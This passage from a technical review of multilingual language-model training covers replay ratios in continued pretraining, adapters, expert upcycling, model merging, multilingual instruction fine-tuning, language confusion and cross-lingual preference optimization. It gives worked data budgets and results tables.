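| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 32.5 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 23.8 |
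| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 26.7 | 30.8 | 26.9 | 44.7 | 30.8 | 27.3 |

Replacing some of the Basque training text with English made the models better at answering questions in Basque. Yet the two versions of Llama 2 7B predicted Basque text about equally well, with perplexities of 3.35 and 3.58. A developer who tracked only the loss on Basque text would have missed that training with more Basque and less English made the model worse at answering Basque questions.

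When trained without English, the 7-billion-parameter model's puzzle score dropped almost to zero in the first few steps and then recovered only partly. By step 100, its parameters had moved seven times as far from their starting values as those of the version trained with English included. Using English for only the first tenth of training worked about as well as using it throughout. Repeatedly averaging the current parameters with earlier ones worked about as well without any English, but the best interval between averages varied by language.

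Llama 3.1 did almost as well without the English text, perhaps because it had already learned more Basque. In Arabic and Indonesian, however, the puzzle scores fell sharply even with English in the mixture. The results show that English text protects a general skill, but Elhady and colleagues didn't report results on English exams, so the study doesn't show whether English answers stay as good as before.

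### How much to replay

In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia and a 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model on German for about 12 billion tokens, with replay shares of 0, 17, 32 and 65 percent. More replay meant less forgetting but weaker German, because the replayed text took the place of German text.

They also tested a method that adjusts the share of replay text during training. It scores each German passage by how much the model still has to learn from it, and each replay passage by how much worse the model has become at predicting it. The model then trains on the highest-scoring passages. In the Nemotron run on German, 24 percent of the selected text was replay.

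For Qwen, the automatic method and a fixed share of 17 percent gave almost the same result. German loss was 1.790 with the automatic method and 1.796 with the fixed share, and loss on general text rose by 0.028 and 0.035. Each result comes from a single run. The fixed shares preserved Qwen's mathematics and reasoning skills better. The automatic method requires a second model already trained on German and an extra pass to score twice as many passages as the model trains on. For most developers, a few short trials with fixed shares would be simpler.

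In the Qwen experiments, the researchers replayed text from Nvidia's collection because Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training text. This still reduced forgetting substantially.

Larger projects have chosen similar shares. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes models for Southeast Asian languages trained on 200 billion tokens, of which 55 percent were regional text, 25 percent English and 20 percent code, a mix chosen after trials of 10 billion tokens each. *OpenSeal* (2026) describes another regional project that used 100 billion tokens of English in a run of 500 billion. Even a large amount of replay doesn't always prevent losses, since English performance fell slightly in the Indian model whose further training was more than half English.

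### What else belongs in the mixture

Training on web text in the new languages may not be enough to preserve a model's reasoning. When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on ordinary text alone, its score in African-language mathematics fell from 24.1 to 23.8. Adding code, mathematics and a small amount of translated text raised it to 30.9.

*Rethinking Multilingual Continual Pretraining* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 combinations of base model, languages and text. Each run used only about 100 million tokens of text, sometimes with 50 million tokens of code added. The table shows how accurately Llama 3.1 8B identified the topic of a news text. The high-resource languages were Chinese and German.

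| Training text | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.6 | 65.9 | 56.9 |
| Ordinary text | 64.2 | 52.5 | 52.0 |
| Translated sentence pairs | 71.4 | 64.1 | 62.9 |

The model got worse in Chinese and German even though the training data included both. Training on ordinary text also lowered accuracy in the low-resource languages it was supposed to help. Adding code to the text recovered some of the loss, raising the high-resource score to 68.5 and the medium-resource score to 62.8. The model may still have been adjusting when these short runs ended, so a longer run could produce better results.

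Training on sentence pairs gave better results on this test but made translation much worse. For translation from high-resource languages into English, the BLEU score fell from 28.0 to 25.5 after training on ordinary text and to 7.5 after training on pairs. The models often added text in other languages after the translation. One translation into Chinese ended with a passage in Marathi. Li and colleagues suspect the cause is the format of the training examples, which placed a labelled sentence in one language next to a labelled sentence in another. If they are right, a developer could keep the pairs and change the format.

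Languages outside the training mixture need testing too. In the runs on Chinese, Cebuano, Marathi, Zulu and Khmer, accuracy in related languages such as Cantonese, Hindi and Xhosa fell in 10 of 12 cases. Adding more languages to the training text seems less risky. Yu and colleagues extended a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model from 20 African languages to 50, and the average score for the first 20 stayed at 58.3. The average for the five added languages that have tests rose from 32.0 to 48.6. Those five had not improved from the earlier training on the first 20.

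### Setting the learning rate

A high learning rate speeds up both learning and forgetting. These four studies used peak rates between 0.00004 and 0.00012. Yu and colleagues tried values from 0.000001 to 0.0002 and found that 0.00005 was the best compromise for Gemma. The best rate depends on the model and on how much text it processes per step, so a developer should run a similar search on a small scale.

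A low learning rate can't replace replay. When Elhady and colleagues trained on Basque alone, cutting the learning rate to a tenth of their usual value raised the puzzle score from 20.1 to 29.4, still far below the original model's 44.7. It also worsened Basque perplexity from 3.58 to 8.29.

### An example budget

Suppose a developer wants to add Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba to an 8-billion-parameter model and has as much text in these languages as Yu and colleagues collected. The developer repeats this text four times and reserves 30 percent of the training run for replay, including code and mathematics.

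| Text | Unique tokens | Tokens in training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.99 billion | 3.96 billion | 40% |
| Hausa | 0.50 billion | 2.00 billion | 20% |
| Yoruba | 0.26 billion | 1.03 billion | 10% |
| English | Ample | 2.0 billion | 20% |
| Code and mathematics | Ample | 1.0 billion | 10% |
| Total | | 10.0 billion | 100% |

The usual rule is six operations per parameter per token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations. At the efficiency that Yu and colleagues achieved on Nvidia's H100 chips, that is roughly 420 GPU-hours, or a little over two days on an eight-chip server. Replay accounts for 30 percent of the computation.

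If the developer could train on only 7 billion tokens, the same shares would leave 4.9 billion for the new languages, or 2.8 epochs instead of four. The model would miss only the later repetitions, which improve it the least.

The developer might decide before training to accept a loss of at most 2 points in English, then test the model after every billion tokens. If the English score falls further, the developer can return to the last good version and raise the share of English in the training data. If people also use the model in French or Swahili, part of the replay data should be in those languages. In the African experiments, Qwen 3 8B kept its English score but lost 3 points in French, although both languages had the same share of the data.

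Continued pretraining may achieve little for languages with only a few million tokens of text. *It's All About In-Context Learning! Teaching Extremely Low-Resource Languages to LLMs* (2025) points out that this training often depends on large amounts of text, and studies putting examples of the language in the prompt instead.

### Adapters

An adapter is a small set of extra parameters that a developer trains while leaving the original ones unchanged. The most common type, LoRA, adds the product of two small matrices to each large matrix in the model. Switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly, so the model's English doesn't change as long as the system uses the adapter only for the new language. But the system then has to recognise the language of each request, and messages that mix languages are awkward to handle.

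LoRA reduces the memory needed for training and adds little computation when the model runs. But freezing the original parameters limits what the model can learn. In the Basque experiments, LoRA without English kept most of the puzzle score (39.6) but scored only 28.0 on the Basque questions. Full training with 20 percent English scored 34.1 on those questions after the same number of steps. Elhady and colleagues note that other researchers have had better results with LoRA after tuning its settings.

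*Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) applies LoRA only to selected layers. The idea is that a model's middle layers do much of its reasoning in a form close to English, while other layers convert text to and from that form. Training only those other layers should then leave the reasoning intact, even without replaying earlier training data.

### Language-specific experts

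A developer can also turn an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, a process called upcycling. *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) describes the basic procedure, in which the developer replaces certain blocks in the model with several blocks of the same shape and adds a router that selects which of them process each token. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) keeps the original block as one of the experts and trains the router to recognise subject areas. The same approach could send English to the original block and Yoruba to a new one.

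The main drawback is higher memory use. If 5.6 billion of a model's 8 billion parameters are in these blocks, adding three experts to each block brings the total to almost 25 billion. Computation rises too if each token uses two experts instead of one.

*Marco-MoE* (2026) presents multilingual models built by upcycling, and pretraining experiments by Dag and colleagues showed that experts can reduce interference. But there seems to be no published test comparing language-specific experts with an ordinary model trained on a well-chosen data mixture using the same amount of computation. Until there is one, the extra memory that experts need is a good reason to try the mixture first.

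### Merging separately trained models

Merging combines the parameters of models that started from the same base. The simplest method is a weighted average:

merged parameter = (1 − λ) × original parameter + λ × adapted parameter

If a parameter is 0.20 in the original model and 0.30 in the adapted one, λ = 0.6 gives a merged value of 0.26. The developer can try several values of λ without further training, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than the original.

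Thede and colleagues merged their German models, trained without replay, with the original models. For Nemotron, merging could give stronger German than automatic replay, but only with substantially more forgetting. Merging is therefore a low-compute way to repair a model that has already forgotten too much, but replay during training is better.

Developers can also merge models trained on different languages. *Model Merging* (2026) combined separate Italian, English, German and Dutch models, and the merged model scored higher than each of them on a school science test. The Dutch score rose from 50 to 69 percent, and the English score rose by 4 points. However, the paper did not compare the merged model with one trained on all four languages. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) found that merging translation models creates problems that don't appear when developers merge models for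 different tasks.

*Merge and Conquer* (2026) used merging to add languages such as Basque and Galician to models that already follow instructions. It trained the base model on the new language, then added the resulting change in parameters to the instruction-tuned version. Merging several languages at once improved performance in almost all of them and made it more even across languages, but each language usually did worse than when it was merged alone.

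*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) provides the closest comparison of merging with mixing. It trained versions of Tiny Aya to reason in several languages. Merging five single-language models may have given the most accurate answers, but the merged model reasoned only in English. Training first on English and then on the other languages gave better reasoning in those languages but less accurate answers. Mixing all the languages from the start gave the best balance. These models were learning to reason rather than learning a language for the first time, so the ranking might differ in continued pretraining.

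Merging can still save money over a model's lifetime, as *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) argues. If better Yoruba text becomes available, the developer can retrain only the Yoruba model and merge again.

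## Instruction fine-tuning in many languages

Instruction fine-tuning takes thousands of examples, while pretraining takes billions of tokens, so a developer can change the balance of languages far more easily in fine-tuning. The developer can use only English examples and rely on transfer to other languages, add a few examples in other languages, or use the same number of examples for every language.

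### How few examples are enough

Early studies found that a few examples in other languages made a large difference. Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on about 4,600 requests and answers, which they had machine-translated from English into 11 other languages. Replacing 40 English examples with translated ones, fewer than four per language, substantially improved the model's answers in those languages. In a second experiment, examples in only five languages besides English also improved answers in six languages that had no examples.

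In 8 of the 12 languages, a model fine-tuned on equal shares of all 12 did about as well as, or better than, a model fine-tuned on that language alone, with a twelfth as many examples in the language. The model's English got worse as the share of English examples shrank.

Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which had been pretrained mostly on English text. They started with 3,200 English conversations written by crowdworkers and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, then Russian, German, Chinese and French. The model's helpfulness ratings rose sharply with the first added language and levelled off after the second, even in languages with no fine-tuning examples. English ratings stayed level. In languages that were rare in Llama 2's pretraining data, the answers looked convincing at first but were mostly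 nonsense.

A few examples can be enough because the model has already learned the language, and fine-tuning mainly shows it how to respond. Part of the improvement may come from the model replying in the right language, since Kew and colleagues gave the lowest rating to any answer in the wrong language. The gains were smaller when the model only had to find an answer in a passage.

Both were substitution studies, so the decline in English that Shaham and colleagues found could come from having fewer English examples.

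Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, found that one model fine-tuned in several languages matched or outperformed separate models for each language, given the same total computation.

### Adding languages without removing English

In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, an addition study. They fine-tuned five base models (Qwen-3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Gemma-3 with 1 and 4 billion) on 22 mixtures of one to ten languages, separately for each of two tasks, for a total of 220 runs.

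One task was school mathematics, with 10,000 training examples per language. The other was API calling, with about 3,000 per language, in which the model turns a user's request into a command for another program. The examples in each language were translations of the same problems. A command counted as correct only if its name and every value exactly matched the expected answer.

The table compares models trained on English and one other language with models trained on English alone. It gives the median change in accuracy, in percentage points, and how often the bilingual model did better across both tasks.

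| Language of the test | Mathematics | API calling | Bilingual model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | +8.4 | +9.3 | 87.5% |
| Another language, not in the training data | +1.6 | +3.4 | 74.4% |
| English | +3.4 | +0.9 | 75.0% |

The gain in English API calling is only three or four of the 399 test questions, but there is no sign in the results that adding a second language harms performance in English.

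Adding more languages continued to improve performance in the low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu), while performance in English, Spanish and Japanese levelled off. The smallest model was the exception on API calling, where its accuracy rose until the mixture had four or five languages and then fell slightly, perhaps because the model had run out of capacity.

Training on a varied mixture of other languages could partly replace examples in the tested language. With the largest model of each family, training on six or nine other languages worked about as well for Spanish and Japanese as training on English plus the language itself. For low-resource languages, training on even nine other languages matched training that included the language in only 62.5 percent of cases and never beat it. "Matched" means the difference was not statistically significant, and on a mathematics test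 with 250 problems, a difference of several points might not be significant.

### More languages or more training?

Each added language also added training data. The English-only mathematics models trained on 10,000 examples, the bilingual ones on 20,000 and the ten-language ones on 100,000. The added examples were translations, so new problems can't explain the gains, but the multilingual models still got more training on the same problems.

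The difference is easiest to see in API calling. All models trained for up to six epochs and updated their parameters once every 512 examples. An English-only model therefore had at most about 35 updates, a bilingual one 71 and a ten-language one about 350. Dhaliwal and colleagues considered six epochs long enough for every model to converge, and they kept the best version from each run, but they did not train an English-only model for as many updates as a multilingual one. Adding paraphrases of the English examples would be an even better control, because it would add both updates and variety without adding a language.

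The researchers also ran a regression, which estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. It controlled for model size and family, the task, whether the model had any fine-tuning, and whether the training data included the tested language. Including the tested language was associated with 8.9 points higher accuracy. With that held constant, going from one training language to ten was associated with a further gain of about 3.6 points.

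The regression does not control for the amount of data. Within each task, the number of examples rises in exact proportion to the number of languages, so no statistical method can separate their effects in these runs. The study is good evidence that translating existing examples helps, but much weaker evidence that the variety of languages is the reason.

### How the task and model size change the result

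Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025), in *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, held the number of languages fixed and varied the amount of data. They kept 10,000 English examples and added up to 5,000 each in Spanish, French, Japanese and Chinese. They also tested Arabic, Korean and Portuguese, which had no training examples.

Cohere's 7-billion-parameter Aya model improved at answering general requests and writing summaries until it had about 400 fine-tuning examples per language. It kept improving at mathematics up to 5,000 examples per language, though more slowly after the first 400. The 35-billion-parameter version gained little from the additional data, because training on English alone had already brought it close to its best results.

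In the table, the first figure is for English examples only and the second is for the full 5,000 examples in each added language. Mathematics scores are percentages. GPT-4o rated the answers to general requests from 1 to 5, and answers in the wrong language automatically received a 1.

| Test | Aya 7B | Aya 35B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, English | 50 / 56 | 76 / 79 | 58 / 63 |
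| Mathematics, Japanese | 7 / 35 | 54 / 54 | 5 / 20 |
| Mathematics, Arabic (no examples) | 1 / 17 | 60 / 65 | 2 / 11 |
| General requests, English | 4.19 / 4.26 | 4.58 / 4.49 | 4.05 / 4.05 |
| General requests, Japanese | 3.48 / 3.73 | 4.16 / 4.11 | 1.71 / 2.35 |
| General requests, Arabic (no examples) | 3.31 / 3.43 | 4.20 / 4.30 | 1.44 / 1.71 |

All three models improved at mathematics in English, as did those in the study by Dhaliwal and colleagues. Ratings of English answers barely changed. The clearest loss in English was in Llama's summaries, whose overlap with reference summaries fell from 0.30 to 0.26 on a scale of 0 to 1.

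Individual scores can be erratic. Aya 35B solved 67 percent of the Spanish mathematics problems with 2,000 examples per language but only 44 percent with 5,000, and nothing in the study explains the drop. A developer shouldn't choose between two data sizes based on one run in one language.

Languages without training examples usually improved along with the others but in most cases did not catch up. The choice of training languages also mattered. Training Aya 7B on English, Spanish and French did little to improve its answers to general requests in languages with non-Latin scripts. Training it on English, Japanese and Chinese helped more. In mathematics, the Spanish and French examples worked slightly better on average. Japanese was an exception, where the model scored 32 percent after training on Japanese and Chinese and 22 percent after training on Spanish and French.

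Real assistants learn many tasks at once, which is harder for small models. When Shimabucoro and colleagues trained Aya 7B on general requests, summaries and mathematics together, its best average mathematics score fell from 41 to 34 percent. The 35-billion-parameter model did at least as well as before, even with fewer mathematics examples.

### Grammar lost after pretraining

Training a model to answer requests can weaken what it learned about a language in pretraining. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* compared base models with their finished versions on 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ in one word form, as in "many details remain" and "many details remains". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent.

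The table averages the largest models from six families. The last column divides the loss by how far the base model was above chance.

| Amount of web text in the language | Base model | Finished model | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 97.9 | 94.5 | 3.3 | 7% |
| High | 93.9 | 89.9 | 3.9 | 9% |
| Medium | 83.2 | 79.0 | 4.2 | 13% |
| Low or none | 65.3 | 62.5 | 2.8 | 18% |

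Whether low-resource languages suffer most depends on the measure. The languages with the least text lost the fewest points of accuracy, but they started closest to chance and lost the largest share of their above-chance accuracy. In the best-resourced languages, the error rate more than doubled, from about 2 percent to 5.5 percent.

A comparison of individual sentence pairs supports the claim more directly. Among pairs on which the base models were equally confident, the odds of a right answer becoming wrong were 2.3 to 4.3 times as high for languages in the lowest group as for those in the highest. But models close to chance also switch from wrong to right more often, and this comparison counts only the switches from right to wrong.

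The loss varied greatly between model families. Gemma 4 31B fell from 85.6 to 76.1 percent, while Qwen 3.5 35B fell only from 83.5 to 82.4. A large loss is therefore avoidable, but companies don't publish enough about their training to show how. The finished models had also gone through other training after pretraining, such as preference training, so instruction fine-tuning may not be the main cause.

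Another possible cause is the test format. Base models read each sentence as plain text, while finished models read it inside chat formatting. Introducing the sentence with a few words in its own language raised the scores of both by about two points and left the difference between them almost unchanged. The test covers only agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, and it measures which sentence a model finds more likely, not how many mistakes it makes in its answers. A developer can run the same test before and after fine-tuning to check whether a particular set of examples harms the model.

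### Human-written, translated and generated examples

Human-written examples show how people ask for things in a language, but there are few of them. The collection that Kew and colleagues drew on has fewer than 10,000 top-rated conversations across more than 30 languages. Translation can turn any English collection into a multilingual one, but translated examples have the same drawbacks as translated pretraining text. A model can also write new examples directly in each language, which avoids translation but can introduce other errors.

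In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 502,818 examples in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian. They translated questions, reading tasks and summarisation texts. They had models write new examples for everyday conversation, safety and requests with formal constraints, where translation would not work well. For instance, an English request to use a certain number of capital letters may make little sense in German, which capitalises every noun.

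Annotators with native or near-native skills then rated samples of about 50 examples per dataset and language. They approved 93 to 100 percent of the translated general questions and 95 to 100 percent of the generated conversations. They approved fewer of the requests with formal constraints (72 percent in Italian and 89 percent in English) because some answers broke the constraints and some requests lacked necessary information. Among the translated examples, they approved only 76 percent of the Spanish ones about tables, compared with at least 97 percent in the other languages. Quality depended more on the type of request than on whether the examples were translated or generated, so a developer should have speakers of each language check each type separately.

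The researchers fine-tuned nine models on this collection and, separately, on the original English datasets. With the multilingual data, seven of the nine models did better on average in other languages, and seven did worse on average in English. Only about 31 percent of the multilingual collection's examples were in English, so the English loss may have occurred because examples in other languages replaced English ones.

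The gain in other languages comes largely from one of the eight tests, which measures safety. Without that test, the multilingual version is ahead for only three of the nine models, mostly because it scores lower on a test of finding answers in a passage. The safety gain may not come from the added languages, because the researchers also replaced unsafe answers to harmful requests in one of the original datasets with refusals.

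None of these studies compares human-written, translated and generated examples of the same requests, so they can't show which kind trains the best model. The usual tests might not show it either. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that choose among fixed options, using human and machine translations of the same questions. In all 23 comparisons, scores were higher when a language model had translated the questions. On a reading test in Tamil, the gap with English was 15.3 points with human translations and 6.2 with the model's. A developer who uses a language model to translate both the training examples and the test could therefore wrongly believe that the gap has almost closed.

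### Replies in the wrong language

A model fine-tuned mostly on English may understand a question in Korean and still answer in English. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, distinguish replies entirely in the wrong language from replies with only individual lines or words in it. Their main measure is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language, according to a language-identification program.

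Across 15 languages, Meta's Llama 3 70B passed a test of replying in the user's language only 46 percent of the time, and only 31 percent in German, which has plenty of training text. Its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, passed 99 percent of the time. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that a smaller Llama 3 often switched to English, while a version fine-tuned in several languages almost never did. For widely written languages, then, a reasonable number of multilingual examples largely solves the problem. Following an English request to write in another language is harder: Llama 3.1 70B passed 81 percent of the time and GPT-4o 92 percent.

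Newer models still have trouble in low-resource languages. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for long texts in 141 languages. All five almost always used the right language when it was one of the best resourced, but in the two groups of languages with the least data, the models differed clearly in how often they did so. In shorter tasks covering 203 languages, models were allowed to decline requests they couldn't handle, but they rarely did and usually gave a poor answer instead. Text in the right language can also be meaningless, as when Llama 2 wrote nonsense for Kew and colleagues that still passed as the right language.

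A model can reason in one language, often English, and answer in another. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model often reasoned in English or Chinese when the question was in Arabic, Bengali, French, Swahili or Telugu, but mostly answered in the user's language. This might bother users who want to check the reasoning, though perhaps not those who read only the answer.

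Developers can also prevent language switches without retraining the model. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined the points at which Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching. The model's first choice was a token in the wrong language 57 percent of the time, but its top three choices included one in the right language 99 percent of the time. A program can therefore block tokens in unwanted languages and let the model choose from the rest. The program has to allow legitimate mixing, such as the abbreviation "AI" in a Japanese sentence. Preference training can also reduce switching, but Choo, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *TLPO* that methods which reward or penalise whole answers can weaken other abilities. Their method adjusts the model only at the tokens where it is likely to switch to the wrong language.

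### Dividing a fixed translation budget

Suppose a developer has 24,000 English examples and can afford to translate 10,000 items into Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Swahili and Tamil. Fine-tuning experiments by Du and colleagues suggest a better division than an equal split of 2,000 per language. They trained models with 27 to 31 billion parameters on 24,000 examples, replacing some of the English ones with examples in one other language. The table shows how many points behind English each language remained.

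| Language | Qwen3.8, no examples | Qwen3.8, 2,000 | Qwen3.8, 8,000 | Gemma 4, no examples | Gemma 4, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Indonesian | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Thai | 8.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| Swahili | 11.9 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 6.0 |
| Tamil | 19.6 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 5.4 |

The researchers treat differences below 1.5 points as noise, so only Qwen3.8's gains in Thai, Swahili and Tamil are clear. English stayed stable. Training Qwen3.8 on 8,000 examples in Tamil alone would narrow the Tamil gap by 7.7 points. Training it on 2,000 each in Tamil, Swahili and Thai would narrow the three gaps by a total of 10.8 points and leave 4,000 examples for other uses.

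These models choose among options and don't write answers, so the developer also needs examples of general requests. Based on the results of Shimabucoro and colleagues, 400 per language is a reasonable start. A possible plan for a model like Qwen3.8 would be:

| Use | General requests | Mathematics, tool use and other tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Indonesian | 400 | 0 | 400 |
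| Thai | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Swahili | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Tamil | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Test questions, 200 per language | | | 1,000 |
| Reserve | | | 2,200 |
| Total | 2,000 | 4,800 | 10,000 |

The developer keeps all 24,000 English examples, so the first run has 30,800 examples and takes at least 28 percent more computation. People should translate or thoroughly check the test questions, even if a model translates the rest.

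English examples can teach a model some tasks in other languages. When Du and colleagues added English mathematics examples, Qwen3.8's accuracy on Tamil mathematics rose from 56 to 84 percent without any Tamil mathematics examples. But when they added English examples of judging whether a document is relevant to a search, Tamil accuracy on that task fell from 94 to 67 percent, while English accuracy changed by less than 3 points. The developer therefore has to test every task in every language after the first run, and can then use the reserve where English examples failed to transfer or did harm.

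If Tamil is still more than 10 points behind, translating more examples will probably help little, since going from 2,000 to 8,000 examples narrowed Qwen3.8's gap by only 2 points. Gemma 4 was 4.6 points behind without any Tamil examples, so switching base models could help more than spending the whole budget on translation.

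## Preference training and reinforcement learning across languages

Preference training depends on comparisons between better and worse answers. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* that many languages have almost no good data of this kind. Developers therefore translate English comparisons, use a model as the judge, or reward answers that agree with the model's own English ones.

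### Learning from a pair of answers

Suppose a user asks in Swahili how long cooked beans keep in a refrigerator. A good answer says three or four days, a bad one says two weeks, and a judge prefers the good one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on such pairs by lowering this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(good now ÷ good before) − log(bad now ÷ bad before)])

"Good now" is the probability the model currently gives the good answer, and "good before" is the probability the model gave it before preference training. The function σ turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, often 0.1.

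At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. If the good answer becomes twice as likely and the bad one half as likely, the loss falls to 0.626. It also falls, to 0.659, if the good answer becomes half as likely and the bad one a quarter as likely. In the second case, the model has learned to avoid the bad answer without getting better at writing the good one, which is a particular risk in a language it writes poorly.

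DPO uses pairs that the developer collects beforehand. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers during training, and a reward model trained on earlier comparisons scores each one. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### How a judge's weakness spreads

A judge that learned mainly from English comparisons may detect the mistake about the beans in English but miss it in Swahili. Training on its judgments then teaches the model the same mistake. Online training can do more damage than DPO because the model keeps producing whatever the reward model overrates.

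Dang and colleagues compared their reward model's choices with GPT-4 Turbo's on 512 examples per language. The two agreed 87.9 percent of the time in English, 84.4 percent in Turkish and 87.3 percent on average across 23 languages. These figures show no large general drop outside English, but two models can agree because they share a weakness.

Some rewards depend on the language of an answer as well as its content. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (Guo, Wakaki and colleagues, 2026) scored answers by comparing their embeddings with that of a reference answer. Even exact translations of the reference scored higher in some languages than in others, so the team measured the typical score for each language pair and corrected for the difference. In one example, the correction lowered a Korean answer's score from 0.937 to 0.905 and a Chinese answer's from 0.934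 to 0.926, which put the Chinese answer ahead.

### Preference data in 23 languages

Dang and colleagues translated about 50,000 English requests into 22 other languages. Cohere's Command R+ answered each request in the request's language. Command, which works best in English, answered in English, and the researchers translated its answers. The reward model rejected the translated answer in 91 percent of the pairs. Training on these pairs steers a model away from translationese and from any other faults in Command's answers.

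They trained Cohere's Aya 23 8B on several mixtures, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the results with the original model. Training on English comparisons alone gave a win rate of 46.4 percent, averaged over all 23 languages including English. Training on comparisons in all the languages raised it to as much as 53.4 percent. (A rate below 50 can still be an improvement, because the judge may declare a tie.)

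In languages with no preference comparisons in the training data, the win rate was 46.3 percent after training on English and up to 54.9 percent after training on five languages. Both training sets had 50,000 requests, so the gain came from the variety of languages rather than more data. Online training also beat DPO by up to 10.6 points.

With the total fixed at 50,000, this was a substitution study, and the 23-language mixture left English with only about 2,200 requests.

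### Ranking good and bad answers in two languages

DPO treats the Swahili pair and its English original as unrelated examples. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, put all four answers in one ranking for each Swahili request:

1. the good answer in Swahili
2. the good answer in English
3. the bad answer in Swahili
4. the bad answer in English

Training penalises the model for each pair of answers it ranks in the wrong order, with larger penalties for more serious mistakes. It also teaches the model to write the good Swahili answer, which counters the risk that all the answers become less likely.

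The researchers used GPT-5 to translate 3,000 English comparisons into each of five languages. The table gives win rates against the same model without preference training, in the added language and then in English. The DPO models were trained on the same comparisons.

| Added language | Llama 3 8B, DPO | Llama 3 8B, ranking | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 60.4 / 58.5 | 62.4 / 57.2 | 56.1 / 65.6 | 63.1 / 57.1 |
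| Indonesian | 60.4 / 61.3 | 68.4 / 64.4 | 58.5 / 61.1 | 68.2 / 61.9 |
| Korean | 66.0 / 56.8 | 68.8 / 59.1 | 52.9 / 69.7 | 63.7 / 64.4 |
| Swahili | 47.0 / 58.0 | 62.2 / 60.1 | 27.3 / 54.9 | 52.0 / 57.8 |
| Bengali | 36.9 / 57.8 | 55.7 / 57.6 | 24.6 / 55.5 | 48.6 / 55.9 |

In Swahili and Bengali, ordinary DPO made both models worse than they were without preference training. Ranking prevented most of this harm, but it can't make up for a base model that is very weak in the language. Llama 2 7B still won only 43.7 percent of comparisons in Swahili and 36.8 percent in Bengali.

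English improved in every case, though Mistral gained less from ranking than from DPO when the added language was Chinese or Korean. Corrected for answer length, its English win rate in the Chinese run was 50.6 percent, practically no gain. The comparison also starts from an already fine-tuned model, so it can't show whether that fine-tuning had weakened the model's English.

GPT-5 both translated the training data and judged the answers, and may favour its own style of Swahili. A separate reward model also scored the ranking method highest in nearly all cases.

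The order of the four answers matters too. Placing the bad Swahili answer above the good English one raised Llama 3's Swahili win rate from 62.2 to 67.1 percent, but the same change slightly lowered the rate in each of the other four languages.

### Rewarding agreement with English

*MAPO* (She, Zou and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that does not need a judge fluent in the weaker language. The model solves each problem in English and in the weaker language, and a translation model estimates how closely each non-English solution matches the English one. The closest matches become the preferred answers. The paper reports gains of 16.2, 6.1 and 13.3 percent on three multilingual mathematics tests. Because the method treats the English solution as the standard, it cannot correct mistakes in English.

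The gains may not extend far beyond mathematics. Guo and colleagues ran one round of the method on three small models, using a mix of everyday, factual and reasoning questions. Each model's average score across five tests changed by less than 0.3 points.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, let each language influence the other. Their method, direct consistency optimization (DCO), takes a question and a list of possible answers in two languages. It then trains the model towards a new set of probabilities in each:

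new probability ∝ old probability × (probability in the other language)^β

The sign ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives answer A a probability of 80 percent and answer B 20 percent in English, but 40 and 60 percent in Swahili. With β = 1, the products are 0.32 for A and 0.12 for B, so the new probabilities are 73 and 27 percent in both languages. The more likely answer in Swahili changes from B to A because the model favored A more strongly in English than it favored B in Swahili.

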